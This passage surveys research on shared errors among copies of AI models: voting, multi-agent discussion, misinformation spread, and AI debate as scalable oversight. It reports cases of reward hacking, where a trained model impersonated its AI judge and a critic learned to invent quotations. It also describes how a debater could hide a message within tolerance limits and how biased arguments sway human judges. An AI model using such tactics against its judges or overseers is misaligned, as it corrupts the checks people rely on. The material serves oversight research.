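Beaumaster and Schrater looked for the same pattern in three large collections of human judgments. In the first, CIFAR-10H, 2,571 people labelled 10,000 small images. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected these labels to record where people are uncertain (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019). The second contained judgments of the emotions actors portrayed in video clips, and the third contained forecasts of world events.

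On the images, three people were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. In each of the other two collections, they were all wrong 2.7 times as often. The figure for images is high partly because people rarely misread an image, which makes the expected rate of triple errors tiny. If errors were independent, the rate of triple errors would fall by a factor of 2.7 to 46 from less accurate groups of people to more accurate ones, depending on the collection. It actually fell by a factor of 1.6 to 3.8.

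The most accurate tenth of the forecasters provide a rough comparison with Opus. Three of them were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. These figures imply that each was wrong about 11% of the time, like Opus on hinted teammates, and that three of them were equivalent to about 1.6 independent observers, compared with 1.11 for three copies of Opus. The tasks were very different, so this doesn't establish that people in general share fewer errors than copies of a model. The forecasters were also separate people, so they are more like a mixed team of models than a team of copies. As with the language models' forecasts, luck may account for some of their shared errors.

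Shared errors helped when everyone in a group had to be right. In groups of three from the top third of forecasters, all three were right on 64.5% of questions, compared with an expected 55.5%.

The forecasting data also suggest that shared information matters more than shared methods. After allowing for difficulty and accuracy, two forecasters with the same randomly assigned training were no more likely to be wrong together than two with different training. Members of the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as members of different teams. The team result is only an association, because team membership may not have been random. The training result does not mean that common training is harmless for copies of a language model, because they share more than a training course.

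### Testing the team before using it

Beaumaster and Schrater propose a test, which they call the Blind-Spot Gate, for deciding whether a team should act on a model's readings. It estimates the benefit of doing so as

benefit with no errors + sum of qᵤcᵤ + sum of mᵤᵥIᵤᵥ.

Here qᵤ is the chance that belief u is wrong, and cᵤ is the change in benefit when only that belief is wrong. The chance that beliefs u and v are both wrong is mᵤᵥ, and Iᵤᵥ is the extra change in benefit when both are wrong. Replaying simulated games with one or two deliberately wrong beliefs gives c and I. The model only has to provide readings, from which q and m are measured. If the total is positive, the team acts on the readings.

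Suppose a team gains 10 points by acting, minus 1 point for each of its two beliefs that is wrong and another 60 if both are wrong. If each belief is wrong 20% of the time, the expected benefit is 10 − 0.4 − 0.04 × 60 = 7.2 points with independent errors and 10 − 0.4 − 0.2 × 60 = −2.4 points with fully shared errors. The team should therefore act in the first case but not the second, although its beliefs are equally accurate in both.

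Beaumaster and Schrater tried the test on 57 combinations of teams and settings. They randomly split the games 20 times, using one half to make each decision and the other half to judge it. They approved an average of 3.2 clearly harmful combinations per split when they relied on accuracy alone, and none when they used the new test. However, the new test also led them to reject about nine combinations per split that appeared beneficial. Trying the team out directly and requiring a clearly positive result was just as safe. The new test is most useful when few trial games are available, since it led to better decisions than a simple direct trial with up to 20 games but worse ones with 80 or more.

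Beaumaster and Schrater had developed the test on these same combinations, so they registered predictions for other systems before testing it further. Their predictions held for seven programs that inferred workers' rules. But for a system that inferred Hanabi conventions by statistical calculation, they predicted that the test would approve no clearly harmful case in any of 20 splits, and it approved one in one split. Direct measurement led to the same mistake in that split. They also predicted that including the effect of all three observers misreading one teammate would make the estimates more accurate in at least 15 of 20 splits, but it did so in only six, probably because 250 games were too few to measure that effect reliably.

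The test can miss the effects of many simultaneous errors because it considers only pairs. It also requires a simulation in which researchers can insert wrong beliefs and measure the consequences. They can do this for a card game, but it would be much harder for a team of AI agents reviewing contracts. Deciding what to do is a different problem from reading a teammate correctly. In *Theory of Scene* (2026), identical agents acting without communication failed to divide targets among themselves.

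A simpler precaution is to act only on readings supported by evidence. With the statistical system, Beaumaster and Schrater withheld hints that depended on a convention until the system had evidence about the receiver. In all 30 settings they tried, this worked better than giving only safe hints. It also worked better than acting on every reading. The same precaution would prevent copies of a language model from acting on a shared default such as "A". It would not prevent errors about the hinted teammates whom every copy misreads, because the copies have evidence about them and agree on the wrong reading.

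## Discussion among models until they agree

The Hanabi observers formed their readings separately, and nobody compared them before the team acted. In a discussion, a copy that noticed something the others missed might convince them, but it might also adopt their view.

Most later studies build on a protocol from Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*:

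1. Several copies of a model answer a question separately and explain their reasoning.
2. Each copy receives the others' answers, with a request to use them as advice and give an updated answer.
3. The copies repeat step 2 for a few rounds or until they agree. If they still disagree at the end, a vote usually decides.

In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy correctly calculated a total of 595 gems. The other set up the wrong equation, tried some values and answered 225. After reading the correct solution, the second copy used the right number of rubies, 140, but miscounted the emeralds and answered 560. In the next round it changed its answer to 595.

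Du and colleagues tested three copies of an early ChatGPT model on 100 problems of each kind, with two rounds of discussion.

| | Arithmetic | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 67.0% | 77.0% |
| Vote of three copies | 69.0% | 81.0% |
| Discussion | 81.8% | 85.0% |

Discussion's advantage over voting is large in arithmetic but within the margin of error in school mathematics. Discussion also raised accuracy from 66.0% to 73.8% on biographies of computer scientists and from 63.9% to 71.1% on exam questions. Du and colleagues did not test voting on these two tasks because they considered the answers hard to compare. That is true of biographies, but the exam questions were multiple choice, so votes would have been easy to count.

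In some cases all the copies began with wrong answers and ended with the right one, which a vote on their first answers couldn't have produced. In others they agreed on a wrong answer and confidently said it was correct.

### How a majority reinforces its mistake

*Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) gives a mathematical account of how models come to agree on a wrong answer. It assumes that an agent infers a "concept", meaning what the question is about, and answers accordingly. For example, an agent that takes the riddle "How many months have 28 days?" to mean "at least 28 days" answers twelve, while one that takes it to mean "only 28 days" answers one.

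The other agents' answers serve as further evidence about the concept. With two possible readings, the model amounts to multiplying odds:

odds after reading the answers = odds from the question alone × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

Here rⱼ is the probability of answer j under the right reading divided by its probability under the wrong one. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the right reading, a probability of 80%, and each answer of "one" halves those odds. After three such answers, the odds are 1 to 2, or 33%. After five, they are 1 to 8, or 11%.

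The agent multiplies as if each answer were independent evidence. If the five answers come from copies that all misread the riddle for the same reason, they provide little more evidence than one answer, and the odds should have fallen only to about 2 to 1, or a 67% probability.

Estornell and Liu assume that once an agent has settled on a concept, neither the question nor the other answers influence its response any further. This leaves little room for an agent to follow another's calculation and find the faulty step. Under this assumption, they derive three results:

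- With identical copies, the chance that another round changes the most likely concept approaches zero as the number of copies grows.
- As more answers express the same concept, they come to outweigh both the other answers and the question itself.
- The more agents share a misconception, the lower the agents' expected accuracy in the final round.

The results for growing numbers of agents or answers describe limits, so they don't predict what a team of three will do. A shared misconception would also make a plain vote less accurate, so this problem isn't specific to discussion.

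Estornell and Liu also tested the effect of a majority directly. They showed models 11 answers to a question and varied how many supported a randomly chosen option. Models became more likely to choose an option as more answers supported it, although this support was no evidence that the option was right.

### Voting without the discussion

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) argue in *Debate or Vote* that a team that discusses a question and then votes usually owes its success to the vote. In their mathematical model, each agent keeps a tally of points for each possible answer and gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the points. In each round, the agent adds one point for every answer it reads, including its own.

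Suppose five agents each start with three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that each is right 60% of the time. If all five happen to answer correctly, the tally becomes eight to two, and each agent's chance of being right rises to 80%. If only one answers correctly, the tally becomes four to six, and the chance falls to 40%. Averaged over all possible rounds, the chance is

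(3 + 5 × 0.6) / 10 = 0.6,

exactly what it was before the discussion. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's expected belief in the right answer stays the same from round to round if its belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. The condition holds for identical copies that all read one another.

In this example, a vote on the five original answers is right 68.3% of the time, compared with 66.7% after one round of discussion. Each agent is as accurate as before, but all five have read the same answers, so they are more likely to be wrong together.

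The theorem assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If a sound calculation persuades more agents than an unsound one, as in the treasure example, expected accuracy rises. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

Choi and colleagues ran five copies of each of two small models on seven tests. The table gives average accuracy when every copy read all the others' answers. The discussions also ended in a vote.

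| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote, no discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Two rounds of discussion | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Three rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |

For Qwen, the gap between voting and two rounds of discussion comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and discussion scored 76%. The two scored about the same on the other six tests. For Llama, voting was better on most tests. With a larger Qwen model, voting and the best discussion differed by at most 0.3 points on two tests.

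A broader comparison found slightly more favorable results for discussion. *M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on seven text-only tests, comparing Du and colleagues' protocol, using three agents, with a vote of five separate answers. On average, discussion scored 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points higher than voting with four of the models and 0.2 points lower with the fifth. With at most 500 questions per test, differences this small could be partly due to chance.

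### Starting out wrong or giving way

Agents may agree on a wrong answer because they started with the same error, in which case a vote would also have failed. Alternatively, an agent that had the right answer may have abandoned it during the discussion, in which case the discussion itself caused the error.

Keeping the models' first answers shows whether they agreed from the start or only after discussion. If all three of the traveller's chatbots first answered that she needs no visa, their final agreement adds little to those answers. If one first answered that she does need a visa and then changed its answer, she should look at the reason it originally gave.

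Several studies have found that discussion can make a team less accurate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed teams of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in descending order of ability. They compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion. Some of their results, with accuracy before and after discussion, were:

| Team | Everyday knowledge | Exam questions | School mathematics |
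|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| One GPT, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

All ten teams tested became less accurate on questions of everyday knowledge, though some of the drops were small enough to be due to chance. In school mathematics, six of the ten improved. A mathematical argument may be easier to check than a claim about what people usually do, which would give right answers more of an advantage in a discussion.

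More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the other way round. This doesn't necessarily mean wrong answers were more persuasive. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right at first. If agents abandon 10% of the right answers and correct 30% of the wrong ones, they lose eight right answers and gain six, so accuracy falls even though wrong answers were three times as likely to change.

Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Some agents that kept a right answer in the first round gave it up in the second. Deferring to the majority is often sensible, since the majority is more often right, but it is a poor rule for the strongest member of a weak team.

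Wynn and colleagues tried to reduce conformity by telling the models that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers. This did not significantly reduce harmful switches, and in many cases they increased.

In *M3MAD-Bench*, Li and colleagues examined why 100 discussions failed. In 65 of them, the agents reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In another 17, the right answer came up, but the procedure for choosing the final answer missed it. The remaining 18 included every case in which a correct agent conformed to a wrong consensus, along with discussions that deteriorated through repetition or formatting problems.

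At most 18 of the 100 failures were therefore classed as a correct agent giving way. Wynn and colleagues could still find many harmful switches because they counted changes to individual answers, including those that did not alter the team's verdict. Their teams also included much weaker models. But the 65% is not the share of failures that would also have occurred under a vote, because agents can reinforce a wrong assumption without all having started with the same answer.

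### Misinformed agents

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) controlled where an error started by giving a false passage to one, two or all three copies of a model before a discussion. None of the copies had instructions to deceive the others, so the setup resembles a team in which one agent reports in good faith what it read on a misleading web page.

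They compared each discussion with a vote among three separate copies, with the same number having read the passage. Without this comparison, discussion can seem to have helped a team resist the misinformation when the two agents that hadn't read the passage would have outvoted the one that had.

With one misinformed agent, discussion was never significantly better than the vote. When the discussion ended in a vote, it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse on questions of moral judgment for all three models tested. With two or three misinformed agents, discussion did better than the vote by up to 24 points. It did better on all three tasks for GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B, but only in some cases for Llama-3.3-70B.

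A made-up example shows why the number of misinformed copies matters. Suppose that, on yes/no questions, an uninformed copy is right 80% of the time and a misinformed copy 20%. If they err independently, a majority vote of three copies is right 70% of the time when one is misinformed and 30% when two are. Discussion has more to gain when two are misinformed, because the vote usually fails, whereas discussion with only one gives that copy a chance to persuade the others, who would otherwise have outvoted it.

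Correction by an uninformed agent can't be the whole explanation, because discussion also helped some teams in which all three agents had read the false passage. Such teams still scored 16 to 45 points below a single uninformed copy. In teams with no misinformation, discussion and voting were nearly always indistinguishable, which supports Choi and colleagues' result.

When an uninformed agent disagreed with a misinformed one, it adopted the other's answer no more often than when it disagreed with another uninformed agent. But a misinformed agent had many more chances to change another agent's answer, because it disagreed with any given agent 50% to 93% of the time, compared with 7% to 39% for an uninformed agent.

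Other agents adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (at most 17%). Becker and colleagues tried using the last speaker's answer as the team's answer. On moral questions with one misinformed agent, this was less accurate than a final vote, mainly because the misinformed agent sometimes spoke last.

When all three agents had read the false passage, a one-sentence warning at the start that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and task. The gain was as large as 18 points with a final vote. When the passage was true or absent, the warning did not reduce accuracy by a statistically significant amount. Adding an agent to list unsupported claims before the vote never helped, possibly because the other agents had already stated their solutions by then.

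These results may overstate the harm in everyday use. The discussions used only passages that two other language models had judged likely to mislead, and these were much more harmful than the average passage on two of the three tasks. Discussion also used more tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) than the vote did, at 10,000 to 50,000 per question compared with 900 to 4,800.

### Changing the team or the rules

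Mixing models can help a weak team, but it is often simpler to use the best model alone. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, discussion raised the accuracy of a team with one of each model from 57.8% to 63.4% on exam questions, but GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6%. Li and colleagues found that mixed teams using Du and colleagues' protocol averaged 72.9% on three text tests, the same as teams of copies of the best model. In Du and colleagues' own test of mixing, ChatGPT and Google's Bard solved 17 of 20 mathematics problems through discussion, compared with 14 for ChatGPT alone and 11 for Bard alone, but 20 problems are too few to establish an advantage.

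Another option is to give copies of one model different roles. Choi and colleagues assigned roles such as doctor and psychologist for medical questions. Discussion scored 84.2%, slightly better than the 82.4% from a vote among the same agents. In school mathematics, with roles such as lawyer and economist, two rounds of discussion scored 80.3%, while the vote scored 93.7%.

Requiring one agent to disagree worked poorly. Li and colleagues tested a protocol in which one agent, the devil's advocate, had to challenge the other. On text questions, the protocol was less accurate on average than a single answer for all five models. GPT-4o-mini, for example, scored 60.1% with the protocol and 66.2% with a single answer. An agent that must object will also object to correct answers, and weaker models may be less able to dismiss a bad objection.

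A gentler way to preserve disagreement is to limit which answers agents read. Estornell and Liu select the answers that differ most from one another, so that ten versions of the same argument don't outweigh a different one. They also keep the answers most relevant to the question, and have a model list the misconceptions in each answer and write a corrected version.

With all three changes, six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 79% on exam questions, compared with 74% for ordinary discussion and 73% for one copy. Six copies of Mistral did no better than one copy on the same questions. Estornell and Liu did not include a vote in this comparison, so their results don't show whether the modified discussion would beat a vote. Favouring unusual answers also gives wrong minority answers more influence when the majority is right.

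Sharing confidence might help agents decide whose answer to trust, but only if confident answers are more often right. When Du and colleagues asked copies of a model how confident they were, the copies reported high confidence even on facts about which they gave different answers. How easily a copy could be persuaded to change its answer was more informative, since persuasion was very hard when many copies had given the same answer. It would be just as hard if all the copies shared the same error.

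To make agents less likely to abandon correct answers, Choi and colleagues had each agent keep its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. After two rounds, this raised Qwen's average accuracy to 76.3%, almost the 76.9% achieved by voting without discussion. In another test, they used the answer key to stop agents from changing correct answers, and accuracy rose to 82.9% after five rounds. Answer keys aren't available in ordinary use, but for some tasks a calculator, a test run of a program or a reliable document can show which answer to keep.

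## Debate between two AI systems before a judge

In a discussion, an agent that has the right answer may abandon it because the others disagree. A judged debate rewards disagreement instead. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed such debates as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't check directly. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

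Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow the one line of argument the debaters chose, without having to think of either point independently.

Irving and colleagues also show how a judge who can do only simple sums could settle a much harder question. Suppose Alice claims there are 170 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also state how many are below 500 and how many are above. If her two figures add up to 170, at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that range in half, and they repeat the process. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

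"AI Safety via Debate" proves that, with perfect players, debate can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only moderately with the size of the question, however long the calculation takes. The paper calls the result an analogy, because real systems are not perfect players. Its case for using debate in practice relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which it leaves to experiment.

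Equal ability between the debaters helps the judge, as it helps a novice judge a game of Go. The novice can't tell whether a professional's move is good, but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals. If one player were weak, a bad move might go unpunished. The usual plan is therefore to train a model against a copy of itself, as *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes, so that the opponent improves whenever the model does. The copy also has the same knowledge as the model, so it can recognize a deliberately false answer, but it is likely to share any honest mistake.

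In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Later experiments often assign the sides. For example, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) made models argue for the right answer exactly half the time. With assigned sides, a debater can't win by conceding, so the tendency to side with the majority, which spoils many discussions, has no effect. But an objection is weaker evidence of a flaw, because the opponent has to object to correct answers too.

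### Flaws that the opponent misses

Assigning the two systems opposing sides gives each a reason to look for flaws in the other's argument but does not help it find them. A debate exposes a flaw only if the opponent finds it and the judge understands the objection.

Suppose Alice gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 contain a flaw that she missed. Bob has to argue against all 1,000. When he points out a real flaw, the judge understands it 90% of the time. When he can't find one, he raises an unfounded objection, which convinces the judge 5% of the time. The judge never notices a flaw unaided. The results then depend on how many of Alice's unnoticed flaws Bob also misses:

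| | Bob misses 30% | Bob misses 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers the judge rejects (of 200) | 129 | 44 |
| Correct answers the judge rejects (of 800) | 40 | 40 |
| Flawed share of accepted answers | 8.5% | 17.0% |
| Correct verdicts | 88.9% | 80.4% |

Accepting every answer without a debate would be right 80% of the time, so the debate in the second column achieves almost nothing. A better judge would hardly help, since even one who understood every real flaw would reject only 48 of the 200 flawed answers. Bob never mentions the flaws in the other 152.

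The second column may be closer to what happens between copies, which repeated most of one another's errors in Chen's comparison. But those copies answered the questions separately. An opponent that examines a finished answer may find some errors that it would have made when answering the question itself.

The judge can also share the debaters' mistake. Take the tenant whose two chatbots argue about whether her lease lets the landlord keep the deposit. Suppose a new law has made such clauses void, but neither she nor the chatbots know about it. The chatbots argue about what the clause means, and she may decide that the landlord's side has the better reading. The chatbot on her side has every incentive to mention the law, since that would win the debate, but it doesn't know about the law and so leaves the clause's validity unchallenged.

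### Arguments too long to check

Debate can also fail when the opponent knows the conclusion is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a debater gives a long argument with a mistake that neither side can find.

For example, fast tests can show whether a number several hundred digits long is prime without revealing its factors. Suppose Alice claims that such a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and states, for each range, that nothing in it divides the number. Exactly one of these statements is false. Bob knows that the number isn't prime, but to find the false statement he would have to find the factor, which could take longer than the age of the universe. If he picks a range at random, Alice's statement about it will almost certainly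 be true. An opponent from another developer would have the same problem, and Alice doesn't know which statement is false either.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a remedy in which Bob estimates the probability that each of Alice's statements is true, rather than having to find the false one. Alice then has to challenge one of his estimates. If she can't tell which statement is false, she can't pick out an estimate that is badly wrong. The method works only for stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change because of small errors in the estimates. Alice's argument about the 1,000 ranges is not stable, because one false statement overturns it.

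*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into parts. Bob then either shows that her argument depends too heavily on a few of them, in which case she loses, or picks one part for further debate. The debate continues until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on it support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding an error if he checks one of the 66 at random, and about a 94% chance if he checks ten. If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the claim, she may be wrong about only one, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. In that case, the protocol lets him object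 that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

When Alice has to split claims three times before a person can judge the parts, one pass has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false part. About 300 passes would find one 99% of the time, even though splitting each claim into 99 parts at each of three levels produces nearly a million parts. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only as a "black box", a source of answers whose workings the debaters can't exploit.

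Bob doesn't have to recognise Alice's mistake in this protocol. He chooses parts at random, so even a copy of Alice with exactly the same blind spot would eventually reach a false part. This protection assumes that all parties agree beforehand on how the parts determine the conclusion, and that the human answers are correct. If most of the papers repeat the same mistake, or if the person judging one of them shares its false premise, the protocol will confirm the wrong conclusion. If Bob is a copy of Alice and predicts people's answers to save their time, he may predict wrongly in the same cases as she does.

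### What else the judge learns

A debate that reaches the right verdict can still mislead the judge about something else. Suppose one debater correctly argues that a drug is safe. It could cite any of 20 sound studies, but cites only those that make one manufacturer look good. Its opponent gains nothing by objecting, because the studies are sound and the verdict would stay the same.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a mathematical version of this kind of debate. Alice takes the judge through a long calculation in which each step has a random outcome, and at each step she reports the probability of that outcome. If Bob challenges a report, the judge estimates the probability independently and rules against Alice only if she was off by more than a fixed tolerance. Alice, Bob and the judge all know the method of calculation and can consult the same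 source of human judgments.

The tolerance lets Alice send a message. Suppose the true probability at each step is 50%, and she can report 51% or 49% without losing. Each step's outcome is then drawn using the probability she reports. One outcome reveals almost nothing about which figure she is using, but if she reports the same figure for 10,000 steps, anyone who counts the outcomes could identify it about 98% of the time. Small deviations barely change her chance of winning, while the amount of information she conveys can grow in proportion to the number of steps.

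As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have Bob look for small deviations that persist over many steps, which makes more work for the judge. The result doesn't require the debaters to be copies. But a copy of Alice might share her leaning, which would make it a poor choice to watch for these deviations.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Two 2024 studies of debate had mixed results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read a text hidden from the judge, and debate made the judge more accurate. Some of that benefit may have come from the passages the debaters quoted. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) added tasks in which the weaker AI judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat consultancy, in which a single system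 argues for an answer and the judge asks questions, when the consultant's answer was randomly assigned. However, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) investigates when debate helps. In its protocol, a model solves a problem and argues for its solution. A critic, which is a copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and explains why. A weaker model from the same family then decides whether the solution is correct. The paper compares this protocol with a form of consultancy in which the model defends its own solution rather than an assigned one. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles.

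They scored judges by macro-F1, the average of the F1 score for recognising correct solutions and the F1 score for recognising wrong ones. The table shows how many points the judge gained when there was a critic.

| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
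| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less itself when it had a critic to summarise. For gpt-oss, the judge checked the solution in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one.

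Copies were therefore useful critics in three cases out of five. One reason is that checking a solution is easier than producing one. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems but judged 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. Part of that difference comes from guessing, which is right much more often on a yes/no question.

As one would expect from copies, the critics' remaining errors were mostly endorsements of wrong solutions, and they rarely invented objections to correct ones. In the successful pairings, the judge improved with the critic's help but was also limited by the critic's ability, scoring within three points of it. Elasky and colleagues didn't try critics from other model families, which might have caught some of the wrong solutions that the copies endorsed. They tested only five pairings, so their two conditions are a hypothesis that fits the results rather than an established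 rule.

In 94% to 99% of cases in the successful pairings, judges reached the same verdict from the solution and the critic's first response alone as they did after a full debate. A user who wants a solution checked could therefore ask for one critique and skip the rebuttals.

### Training a model through debate

Debate may matter more during training, when a model has many chances to learn what its judge will accept. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studies training in which an AI judge rewards a model's answers. The model can learn to please the judge without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking.

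Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite served as the judge and did not change during training. In the ordinary version, the model was prompted to act as Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same weights, with a different prompt, also played Bob, who criticised the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob received the rest.

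Without Bob, Alice learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and its rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge remained much more reliable.

| Training method | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
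| AI judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key instead of a judge | 77.3% |

The small difference in peak accuracy understates the benefit. Without an answer key, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so it matters that accuracy doesn't collapse afterwards.

Bob became a less honest critic as training went on. His usual prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early on he often did. Later he rarely conceded, because objecting earned him more reward, and he began to quibble about the wording of problems. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length, Bob learned to invent quotations. When his critiques had no word limit, he won almost every time by writing more. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it.

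The judge and the trained model had similar designs and training data. Kenton and colleagues warn that people supervising a far more capable system could fail in quite different ways. They also note that developers may well use one generation of a model to judge the next, which would make the similarity realistic. Because they used mathematics, it remains unclear whether the method works for tasks without clear right answers. On those tasks, a false belief that the model shares with its judge could go unchallenged throughout training.

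### People and AI models as judges

People differ from the debaters more than any language model does, so they might catch errors that a related model would accept. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human judges with language models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated statements about little-known developments in science and technology, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. The judges chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterward.

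Among people who judged alone, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read the debate. People who heard a single consultant did not improve, with 51.3% right before and 48.8% after. However, the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so judges who ended up guessing would also have appeared to improve. The group's final score (53 of 92 people) is not clearly better than chance. In a second group, who later discussed the question with other people, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate. This provides some further support, although the rise was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

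The AI judges had no such pattern:

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of these changes in accuracy, only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4, which is related to the debaters, became less accurate. But it is the only related judge, and the several unrelated judges changed in both directions, so these results aren't evidence that related models make worse judges.

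The study's title could mislead readers about who judged better. Every AI judge except Gemma was still far more accurate after the debate than the people were. Most also began with so many right answers that they had little to correct. To create more room for correction, Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold a false general belief about the topic. After the debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy in these cases fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model that keeps a belief because it was instructed to may not be comparable to a person who is sincerely mistaken.

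Similarity among the judges may matter too. Mixed panels of seven judges, drawn from a pool of five models, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% accuracy after discussing a debate they had read. Panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be chance. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In the mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the different results may not be due to the choice of models alone.

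Human judges have weaknesses that a debater could exploit. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had language models debate which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story. They rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, use more jargon, include logical fallacies or emphasise favourable information early. The rewritten side accused the culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others. Each of the 369 human judges read one debate. On average, the changes shifted verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

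This may be more than such tactics would usually achieve, because Liu and colleagues used six AI models to screen the rewritten debates, keeping a debate only if the changes swayed at least one model in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. But they also gave the debaters a style to follow, and a model trained to win might find a more effective one. The judges were all people and the experiment varied only the style of argument, so it does not show whether the similarity of the two debaters matters.

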